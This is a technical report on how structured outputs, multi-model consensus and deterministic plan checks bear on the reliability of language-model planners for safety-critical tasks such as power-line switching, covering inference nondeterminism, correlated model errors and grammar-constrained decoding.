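# Making language-model planners reliable enough for safety-critical decisions: structured outputs, multi-model consensus and deterministic plan checks

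## The problem, and four properties that are easily confused

A language-model planner is a large language model that proposes a sequence of actions for software, machines or people to carry out. The same kind of model runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but a planner's text goes to a program rather than to a reader, who could ignore it. The program turns the text into commands for a robot, a payment system or the switches of an electricity network. The plan is an ordered list of actions with their arguments (which breaker to open, which account to pay), sometimes with branches for what to do if a step fails.

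A language-model planner given the same request twice may produce two different plans, and either may be wrong. Where mistakes have serious consequences, engineers rely on three techniques. They force the output to follow a schema, a machine-readable description of its required fields, types and permitted values. They use consensus, putting the request to several models, or to one model several times, and accepting a plan only if enough of the answers agree. They also run a plan check, a deterministic program that accepts or rejects the plan by fixed rules before it is executed. Each technique guarantees something specific, but none guarantees a correct plan, and the guarantees are easily confused.

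### From tokens to actions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A routine called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

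*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service agent handling a refund request has four possible next tokens: look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask a question (0.142) or deny the request (0.019). An agent that always takes the most likely token looks up the order every time, while one that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities denies the refund in about one run out of fifty. In practice, always taking the most likely token does not remove all variation, because the way a server batches requests can shift the scores slightly.

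In a chat, a different token usually just changes the wording. In a planner, it can change the action, because a parser (a program that reads the finished text) extracts the actions from it. Suppose the text so far is "open breaker B" and the model gives most of the probability to "3" and a little to "1". If "1" is sampled, the command opens a different breaker. The model then computes every later token from text that contains the "1", and once the command has run, the network is also in a different state.

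Testing cannot cover all of this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count roughly 10^94 possible continuations only twenty tokens long.

### What makes a decision safety-critical

Systems are usually classed as safety-critical by the consequences of their failure. In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), Knight described them as systems whose failure might endanger life, cause large economic loss or do extensive environmental damage. Aircraft controls and pacemakers are obvious examples. Knight also included the computers behind electricity generation and distribution, because a widespread loss of supply harms health and safety too.

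Plans also raise the question of whether anyone can undo the harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes plans with irreversible effects, such as a wrong medication recommendation, an unauthorised payment or a collision. A bad draft of a letter wastes a minute of its reader's time, but a command to the wrong breaker cuts the power as soon as it runs, and closing the breaker again does not reverse what happened during the outage.

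Knight's treatment of design software suggests that a planner can be safety-critical even if it only advises and a person carries out the plan. Structural engineers assume that their analysis program is correct, so an error in it can end up in a bridge, and Knight therefore counts the program itself as safety-critical. The same reasoning applies to a planner whose output operators follow without working out the problem themselves.

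*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, covers the computers that control physical equipment. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they may be too unreliable and can fabricate plausible falsehoods. It allows for AI recommendations that support a human operator. The power industry's use of AI seems close to this limit. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use.

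*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a model that proposes which power lines to switch out of service during wildfire-prevention shutoffs. The model writes candidate plans in a restricted grammar, and existing grid software can then parse and test them.

### The example: making a power line safe

A maintenance crew needs to work on a power line, L2. Current can reach the line from both ends, through breaker B3 at one end and breaker B4 at the other. (An open breaker blocks current and a closed one lets it through, which is the reverse of how people speak of doors.) The right plan has four steps:

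1. Open breaker B3.
2. Open breaker B4.
3. Confirm zero voltage on L2.
4. Close earthing switch E2, which connects the line to the ground.

The earth connection protects the crew if somebody re-energises the line by mistake, because the current has an easy path to the ground and the network's protective devices cut it off quickly.

The order of the steps matters as much as their content. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, requires utilities to open every known source of supply, then test for voltage, and only then install protective grounds. The full procedure in OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool* is longer than the example. Its six steps include locking switches open, tagging them and disabling the devices that automatically reclose a breaker. A crew that omits any applicable step must work as though the line were live. The example also replaces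 the temporary grounds that crews attach with a fixed earthing switch.

Two wrong plans will come up repeatedly. The *hospital plan* opens B1 instead of B3. B1 is further upstream and supplies a shared connection point, with one branch running through B3 to L2 and another to a hospital. Opening B1 and B4 cuts off L2, and the voltage test reads zero, but it also cuts off the hospital.

The *early-earthing plan* has the right four actions in the wrong order: open B3, close E2, open B4, confirm zero voltage. When E2 closes, B4 is still closed and L2 is live. The switch therefore connects a live line straight to the ground, causing a short circuit that can destroy equipment and injure anyone nearby.

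### Repeatable, valid, agreed upon, correct

Output is **repeatable** if the same request always gives the same output. Suppose a model produces the early-earthing plan when the decoder always takes the most likely token. If the server also computes the scores identically each time, the planner will propose the same short circuit every time. Hydari and Iqbal make the general point that determinism is different from quality. None of the three techniques secures repeatability, which depends on control over the decoder and the machines that run the model.

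Output is **valid** if it conforms to the schema. Engineers ensure this with constrained decoding, which stops the model from generating any token that would break the schema. A schema for switching plans might require each action to be "open", "close" or "confirm zero voltage", and each argument to name a real device. The hospital plan passes because "open" is an allowed action and B1 is a real breaker.

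This kind of error is much older than language models. Knight recalls that NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because part of the ground software used the wrong units, and a number in the wrong units is still well-formed. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same kind of error in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A model's PDDL text can be grammatically valid but omit an object or a starting fact, which leaves the problem with no solution.

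A plan is **agreed upon** if enough models or samples propose it, whether the threshold is a majority or unanimity. Consensus guarantees agreement because the system acts only on plans that reach the threshold. Suppose three planners read the same network diagram, which was drawn before the hospital was connected and shows only L2 downstream of B1. All three propose the hospital plan, so it meets even a unanimity threshold.

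Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that agreement between models includes both cases in which they are right and cases in which they make the same mistake. Two models that accept the sentence "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" agree as fully as two models that reject it, so agreement alone does not show whether the models are right.

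A plan is **correct** if it achieves the task without breaking a real safety requirement. The hospital plan achieves the task, since L2 is dead and earthed as the crew asked, but it is incorrect because it breaks such a requirement.

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with robots. In one example, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can fulfil the instruction by leaving the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps it from the child. The models received a description of each situation but no list of dangers. A fixed program then checked whether each plan reached the goal and whether any action in it triggered a danger.

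The best planner of the 23 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but produced dangerous plans on 28.3%. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest model in the test, but nearly one in five of its working plans still triggered a danger. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The finding that planning ability and danger avoidance grow at different rates seems more likely to last. Among 18 open models of very different sizes, the share of tasks with a working plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share on which the model avoided danger (whether or not its plan worked) stayed between 38% and 57%.

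Plan checks come closest to securing correctness, but they only ensure that a plan complies with a specification, meaning the formal rules and the model of the world against which the program tests the plan. A rule that E2 may close only after B3 and B4 are open would stop both wrong plans. A looser rule, that E2 may close only when L2 carries no voltage, would stop the early-earthing plan but not the hospital plan, unless somebody had also written a rule about the hospital. Dantas and colleagues treat writing the specification, verifying a plan against it and enforcing the result as separate problems, each of them difficult. Knight observed in 2002 that defective specifications contribute to many serious software failures.

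### When two planners are wrong together

The case for consensus rests on the common intuition that two advisers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Whether this is true depends on more than how good each adviser is.

A planner's error rate is the share of requests on which its plan is wrong. Two planners make *independent* errors if one being wrong on a request makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong on it. Here, their errors are *correlated* if they are wrong on the same requests more often than they would be by chance. Planners that read the out-of-date diagram make correlated errors, however different they are otherwise.

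Gorbett and colleagues give figures that show how much the overlap between models' errors matters. If one model has an error rate of 10% and another has 5%, they make 100 and 50 mistakes on the same 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on about 5% of the first model's 100 mistakes, so both fail on about 5 cases. If their errors overlap as much as possible, all 50 of the second model's mistakes are among the first model's 100, so both fail on 50 cases, ten times as many, although neither model is less accurate.

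The value of a second opinion depends just as sharply on how much the two models' errors overlap. Gorbett and colleagues study true-or-false judgements, where two models that are both wrong give the same answer. Disagreement would reveal 45 of the more accurate model's 50 mistakes if the errors were independent, but none if they overlapped fully.

Consensus catches errors in plans somewhat more easily, because there are many ways to get a plan wrong. If one planner proposes the hospital plan and another the early-earthing plan, both are wrong, but a system that requires unanimity will not act because they disagree. An error gets through when enough planners produce the same wrong plan, and the planners' individual error rates do not show how often that will happen.

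## Why the same request gives different outputs, and what repeatability is worth

A planner can give different plans for the same request for two reasons, and each needs its own remedy. Chat and agent software often deliberately has the decoder pick tokens partly at random. The methods that make servers fast and cheap to run also cause variation as a side effect.

| Source of variation | What differs between two runs | What removes it |
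|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random number that decides the next token | Always taking the most likely token, or reusing the same random numbers |
| Server load | The order in which the chip adds numbers | A fixed order of addition |
| Caching | Whether the server reuses earlier work or repeats it | Turning reuse off |
| Hardware and software | The chips, how many there are, the number format and the program versions | Freezing the installation |
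| Model updates | The model itself | Running a stored copy of the model |

Hydari and Iqbal point out that two seemingly identical requests may differ. An agent program usually adds retrieved documents, tool descriptions and live data to what the user typed. A new voltage reading, for example, gives the planner a different problem to solve. The output can also vary even when the model receives exactly the same text.

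### Temperature and seeds

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of a token. If z_i is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out. In the refund example, the scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The earlier figure of one denial in about fifty runs is for T = 1. At T = 0.5 the agent denies the refund in roughly one run in a thousand, and at T = 2 in about one in thirteen.

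At a temperature of zero (T = 0), the formula would divide by zero, so software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time instead.

With a fixed seed, the decoder still samples, but the sampling is repeatable. Its random numbers come from an algorithm that produces the same random-looking sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. To pick a token, the decoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, each as long as one token's probability, and takes the token whose interval contains the next random number. At T = 1, looking up the order has the interval from 0 to 0.637 and escalating has the interval from 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.7 always selects escalation.

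The seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. If the draw is 0.6371, the agent escalates when the boundary is at 0.6370 but looks up the order when the boundary is at 0.6372. Shifts this small occur, and they also affect decoding at temperature zero.

### Why the output varies at temperature zero

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

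*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, lists eight numbers that give 102 different totals depending on the order in which they are added. The rounding errors in a real model are proportionally much smaller, but the model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

Thinking Machines showed that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same result every time. Many engineers had blamed the hardware for changing the order of calculations, but the test showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. Their reasoning was that language models run mostly on GPUs, which split work among many cores that might finish in a different order each time.

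The order changes because of *batching*: to save time, a server processes many users' requests together, and the GPU's programs divide up the work according to the size of the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two cores. If the request is alone, the program splits the sum between the cores so that neither is idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, both cores have enough to do, so each adds up whole requests from left to right, giving ((a + b) + c) + d.

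The last digits of a user's scores can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, though not on what those people wrote. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests would give the same outputs, but no user sees or controls the whole set.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

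To measure how far the effect of one changed token spreads, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

### Caching, hardware and model updates

Like batching, prefix reuse can make the same request give different outputs. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse the intermediate results it stored for that text. This is especially useful for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step, but it also changes how the server groups its calculations, and so probably the order in which it adds numbers.

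*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero, so that no other user's requests can interfere. The experiment used 80 multi-step tasks in which a model calls software tools, and covered ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. With prefix reuse off, repeated runs matched on all 277,280 tokens. Turning it on changed at least one token in 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the combination.

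Repeating a run with cache reuse on changed the outputs for 9% to 78% of the tasks, because the second run started from a cache that earlier requests had filled. Restoring the cache to a known state made the outputs repeat exactly, so they depended on the state of the cache as well as the request.

The size of the effect also depended on how precisely the model's weights were stored. For one model, the share of affected tasks rose from 37% with 16-bit weights to 83% with weights compressed to about four bits, a common way to fit a model onto cheaper hardware. The models tested were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so these percentages may not hold for the largest models.

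Across 1,300 answers to school mathematics problems, prefix reuse changed 13 wrong answers to right ones and 7 right answers to wrong ones, too few changes to show whether it made the models more or less accurate.

The changes happened where two tokens had nearly equal scores. In the four-bit model, the token changed at 14 of the 33 positions where the top two scores differed by 0.03 to 0.1, and at none of the 8,038 positions where they differed by more than 3. If a planner's choice between B3 and B1 varies at temperature zero, the two breakers probably had almost the same score, and an engineer would want to know that.

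Changing the hardware can have larger effects. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the type and number of GPUs and the batch size, always taking the most likely token. The accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so an early rounding difference can affect many later tokens.

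A provider can also serve a different model under the same name. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran into this while preparing *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of how consistently models answer easy questions. Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left the older model out of their main results.

### Three ways to make a server repeatable

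The most direct remedy is to rewrite the GPU's programs, known as kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order however large the batch is. With such *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower because they can no longer divide up the work in the fastest way for each batch. In a separate test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds for 1,000 short outputs with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

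Repeatable output slows the server for everyone, even if only one user needs it. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415.

Their own system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and corrects the result afterwards:

1. The model writes a stretch of tokens, for example 64, in the ordinary way.
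2. The server recomputes those positions in a single pass that always has the same size, so the order of the additions never changes.
3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one and discards the rest.
4. The model continues from there, and the user sees only the checked tokens.

The check is fairly fast because the server can recompute many tokens in parallel, but has to generate them one at a time. LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second when one request in eleven required repeatable output. When every request required it, the server redid 0% to 11% of the tokens, depending on the workload.

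Zhao and colleagues got less favourable results for LLM-42. In their test, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request needed repeatable output. It discarded 18% of tokens with a model of 8 billion parameters and 45% with a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only some parts of the network. They suggest that a rounding difference can send a token through different parts, after which the two calculations have little in common. They were testing a competitor to their own system, but they also used different models from Gond and colleagues, which may account for much of the disagreement.

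Their system, CoRun, also keeps the ordinary kernels but always gives them work of the same shape. It processes each prompt separately, then generates outputs in batches of a fixed size, 256 in their tests, filling empty places with dummy tokens. For a batch of 32 requests, one generation step took 19 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 33 with CoRun and 88 with batch-invariant kernels. Over whole workloads, CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant version. It performs poorly when the server has few requests. With a single active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the fixed batch size exceeded 64.

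Under what Zhao and colleagues call a determinism contract, CoRun guarantees that the same prompt and seed give the same output regardless of what other requests are running, where the request sits in the batch or the order in which requests arrive. The contract assumes that the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software (including kernel version), number format and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. An operator who replaces a failed GPU with one of a newer architecture could therefore get different plans from the same requests.

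The evidence for the contract is a short test and a mathematical argument that relies on known properties of the kernels. The test used 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens of output, too few to catch a divergence as late as the one in the answers about Feynman, which began at the 103rd token. The test also compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens, a stricter check than comparing the tokens alone, and these matched exactly.

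Many safety-critical planners may need none of these systems. Fast batching matters to a company that serves thousands of users, but a control room might ask for only a few switching plans a day. It can run a stored copy of a model on its own machine, handle one request at a time and turn prefix reuse off. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, every token matched under these conditions. Turning reuse off raised the average time per request there from 0.29 to 0.87 seconds, which would hardly matter when planning maintenance work.

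### What providers promise

Customers who rent a model cannot control the batch, the hardware or the kernels, so they depend on what the provider promises. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023, it offered only a "best effort" in its guide and warned that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Each response carried a fingerprint of the server's configuration, which OpenAI expected to change a few times a year. Even if the seed, settings and fingerprint matched, outputs would only "mostly be identical".

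Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and its documentation describes some variation as "currently not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match.

This limited control may be shrinking. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting in its older interface and does not offer it in the newer one. Either way, a planner that uses such a hosted model should not rely on getting the same plan twice.

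### What repeatability is worth

Repeatability is most useful when something has gone wrong. Suppose a planner proposed the hospital plan, and investigators suspect the out-of-date network diagram. A saved copy of the plan shows what the planner proposed, even if the planner isn't repeatable. To find out why it proposed that plan, the investigators can correct the diagram and run the request again. If the planner is repeatable and the new plan opens B3, the correction caused the change. If the planner isn't repeatable, it might have opened B3 this time anyway, and the investigators would need many runs with each diagram to tell whether the correction mattered.

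Debugging and testing also depend on repeatability. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that a failure may not reappear on replay, even if the engineers recorded the request correctly, because the cache is in a different state. Comparing two versions of a prompt on a shared server is unreliable for the same reason. An auditor also needs a repeatable system to confirm that a given model produced a given plan.

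Repeatability does not improve the plan, since a repeatable planner repeats its mistakes. It can also hide near-ties, because the planner opens B1 on every run even if B1 scores only slightly higher than B3. Some variation is useful, since voting among repeated samples from one model works only if the samples can differ.

The guarantee also covers only identical inputs. Operators phrase requests differently, and each job has its own line and breakers. A planner may always give the same answer to each wording of a request and still answer two wordings differently.

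*Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, measures both kinds of inconsistency. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill but change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times, then used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

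The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but got all sixteen answers right for only 86% of the families on average. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large differences on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on whole families (63.0% against 92.4%). The gap grows partly because one wrong answer in sixteen fails the whole family.

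About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Repeatability would not help with the first group. For each question in the second group, it would make the model either always right or always wrong, and the engineers could not choose which.

For each of the twelve best models, in most of the families with any wrong answer (61% to 85%, depending on the model), the model made errors on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly on every try. A planner that has passed a test on one version of a request may therefore still fail on a close variant. Different models also tended to get the same variant wrong. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once, so a second model may not catch the mistakes of the first.

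The percentages overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models got everything right 83% to 97% of the time. These text results are the better guide for a planner that receives the network as a list of breakers and lines. A planner that reads the network from a drawing is more prone to error, because it must trace paths to tell which breakers feed L2, and the most common single cause of error was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image.

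## How a schema is enforced while the model writes

A program can only carry out a plan it can read. Planners often write in JSON, a text format of named fields and lists. The first step of the power-line plan might be `{"action": "open", "device": "B3"}`. If the model writes "Breaker 3" as the device or forgets a closing bracket, the program must stop or guess what was meant. Engineers can specify the format in the prompt, check the output and retry if it is wrong, or block invalid tokens while the model writes.

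### Asking, retrying and constraining

Describing the schema in the prompt takes little effort but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that an older GPT-4 model followed complex schemas less than 40% of the time, while a newer model with constrained decoding scored 100%. Part of the difference came from the newer model's extra training on complicated schemas. Models have improved since, and Anthropic's current guide, *Structured outputs*, suggests relying on their "natural adherence" for simpler tools when a request has too many schemas to enforce them all.

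With validation and retries, a program checks the finished output against the schema and asks the model again if the output fails. If each attempt is valid with probability v and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − v)^n. With five attempts, that is about 8% at v = 0.4 and one in ten billion at v = 0.99. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a request that produces invalid output once will probably do so again. A planner that always gives the same output for the same request will repeat its formatting mistake unless the program changes the request, for example by adding the error message.

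Constrained decoding makes the invalid output impossible to write in the first place. It works as follows:

1. Before the model starts, software compiles the schema into an automaton or a grammar, which are two kinds of formal description of every valid output.
2. Before each token, the software works out which tokens may come next. A token is permitted if at least one valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token.
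3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
4. The decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and picks a token in the usual way.

Let p(v | s) be the model's probability for token v after the text s, and let V(s) be the set of permitted tokens. In the formula that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use, the masked probability is

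p_C(v | s) = p(v | s) / Z(s) if v is in V(s), and 0 otherwise,

where Z(s) = Σ p(u | s), summed over all permitted tokens u.

Z(s) is the share of probability the model gives to permitted tokens before masking. If the model gives probability only to tokens the schema permits, Z(s) is 1 and the mask changes nothing.

The method works with any decoding rule, including always taking the most likely token, but it needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that this requirement prevented customers of hosted models such as OpenAI's from using it. The providers now apply the mask on their own servers.

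### Choosing a breaker under a mask

Suppose the schema allows the action "open" to take one of three devices, B1, B3 and B4, and the model has written {"action": "open", "device": "B so far. A finite automaton is enough to describe the permitted names. It has a fixed set of states, rules for moving from one state to another as each symbol arrives, a starting state, and one or more accepting states in which the text may end. After the "B", this automaton is in a state from which only "1", "3" and "4" lead anywhere. With invented probabilities, the masking looks like this:

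| Next token | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 7 (no such breaker) | 0.12 | 0 |
| reaker (the start of "Breaker 3") | 0.08 | 0 |

Here Z(s) is 0.80, so each permitted token's probability grows by a factor of 1/0.80, or 1.25. The mask removes a nonexistent breaker and a spelling the program could not read. B1 stays because it is a real breaker, and the hospital plan becomes slightly more likely.

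An engineer could exclude B1 by writing a separate schema for each job, listing only the breakers next to the line. This would stop the hospital plan if the list came from a correct network diagram. It would also prevent the model from giving the right answer for any job that requires opening B1.

### Nested plans and the cost of checking them

Finite automata cannot handle schemas that allow unlimited nesting, such as one in which each step may contain a list of fallback steps, each with fallbacks of its own. Brackets must close in the right order, so the software has to track which ones are still open. A finite automaton stores only its current state, so it needs a different state for every possible sequence of open brackets. JSON has two kinds of bracket, which gives up to 2,047 sequences for ten levels of nesting, and if depth is unlimited, no fixed number of states is enough.

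A context-free grammar solves this with rules that can refer to themselves, such as "a step is an action, a device and a list of steps". A program can follow such a grammar with a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. The automaton puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes it when the matching bracket arrives. According to *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026), the constrained-decoding library Outlines uses regular expressions and finite automata, while the more recent XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars.

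Most of the computation goes into working out which tokens are permitted, since a naive engine would test the whole vocabulary before generating each token. The model's tokens also don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. One token might contain the last digit of a device name, the closing quotation mark and a bracket, while another might contain only half a word. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this misalignment the main source of complexity in these engines.

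Current engines reduce the computation needed during generation by doing most of the work in advance. *XGrammar-2* (2026) explains that the original XGrammar sorts tokens into those it can always accept, those it can always reject and those that depend on context, so it only has to check the last group while the model writes. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) combine the conditions for all tokens into a single test of the parser's stack. Their method computed masks up to 30 times faster than earlier engines for JSON schemas and up to 700 times faster for programming languages, and models generated text almost as fast as without constraints. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) groups tokens that the grammar treats alike, which leaves fewer to check.

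Preparing a grammar in advance helps less if each job has its own list of breakers, because every new list needs a new grammar. Anthropic stores a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use and warns that the first request with a new schema takes longer. XGrammar-2 addresses schemas that arrive while the server is running, and *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) goes further by addressing grammars that change partway through an output.

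### The guarantee and its exceptions

If the model finishes normally and the engine has no bugs, the output conforms to the grammar that the engine compiled from the schema. This is because the mask allows a token only if the text can still become a valid output, and allows the text to end only when the output is complete.

Every request has a limit on output tokens, and a model that reaches it before finishing leaves only the beginning of a valid plan. In 2024, the software developer Willison quoted a warning from OpenAI's Ted Sanders that a confused model can keep writing technically valid output without ever closing the object, until it reaches the limit. Truncation is particularly dangerous if a program executes steps as they arrive. If the power-line plan stopped after its second step, L2 would be disconnected, but nobody would have tested or earthed it. The program should wait for the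 complete plan and check why the model stopped.

A model may also refuse a request on safety grounds, and the refusal might not follow the schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes a separate field for refusals. Anthropic's API gives refusal as the reason the model stopped, but returns status code 200, which normally means success. Software that checks only for failed requests could therefore try to parse a refusal as a plan.

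Providers also support only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. The table compares Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's guide and Google's *Structured outputs* as they stood between August and October 2026.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemas that refer to themselves | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | No | Yes, except for fine-tuned models | Yes |
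| Length of a list | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Minimum and maximum, except for fine-tuned models | Minimum and maximum |
| Size of the schema | 24 optional parameters, 16 with alternative types, 180 seconds to compile | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | May reject very large or deeply nested schemas |

Anthropic's interface returns an error if a schema contains an unsupported rule. Most of its software libraries avoid the error by moving the rule into the field's description, and many then check the finished response against the original schema. The mask therefore doesn't enforce a rule such as "at least 100" while the model writes. The rule is only an instruction to the model, and catching violations depends on the later check. One TypeScript helper skips that check, so a value of 50 would pass unnoticed.

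Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of values from a closed list, so a model may return "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema lists only "Conversation topic 3", with no error. This would be a serious hazard if two devices had names that differed only in capitals, and the guide advises against lists whose values differ only in that way.

Rules that link fields are harder to express in a schema. A schema can offer a choice of objects, so that "open" takes a breaker and "close" takes an earthing switch. Requiring four steps to name four different devices is impractical, because with 100 devices the schema would have to list about 94 million combinations. JSON Schema has conditional keywords for some links between fields, but none of the three guides lists them as supported. A rule that B1 may open only if the hospital has another supply depends on the state of the network, which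 no schema describes. The plan check handles rules about the order of actions.

The engine can also be wrong. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* reports that one existing engine fails to mask invalid tokens in some contexts. Constrained decoding also assumes that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, and Dang and Ermon show that masking each position separately can then allow invalid output: "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a model that takes the full stop from each writes "..". Their exact method for such models handles only constraints that a finite automaton can express. It seems prudent to validate a planner's finished output even with constrained decoding on, since the check takes almost no compute.

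### How masking distorts the model's choices

The mask depends on whether the text can still become valid, but not on how likely the model is to complete it validly. Suppose a model begins its output with A or B, each with probability 0.5. Without the mask, it reaches a valid ending 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

| Method | Valid output starting with A | Valid output starting with B | Invalid output |
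|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Discarding invalid whole outputs | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Masking token by token | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Without constraints, half of the outputs are valid, and nine in ten of the valid ones start with B. Discarding the invalid outputs keeps that ratio. Masking changes it to 50:50, because both A and B can lead to a valid output, so the mask leaves the model's even first choice unchanged. If the model picks A, the mask then forces it into an ending that it would rarely have written.

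In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the masked probability of a whole valid output is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values along the way. If each ending is one token, Z is 1 at the first token for both outputs. At the second token, Z is 0.1 after A, which turns 0.05 into 0.5, and 0.9 after B, which turns 0.45 into 0.5. Masking therefore raises the probability most for the outputs that needed the most correction. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from earlier work in which a model assigns equal probability to all 17 valid strings. Under masking, it produces one of them half the time, when that string's share should be 1 in 17.

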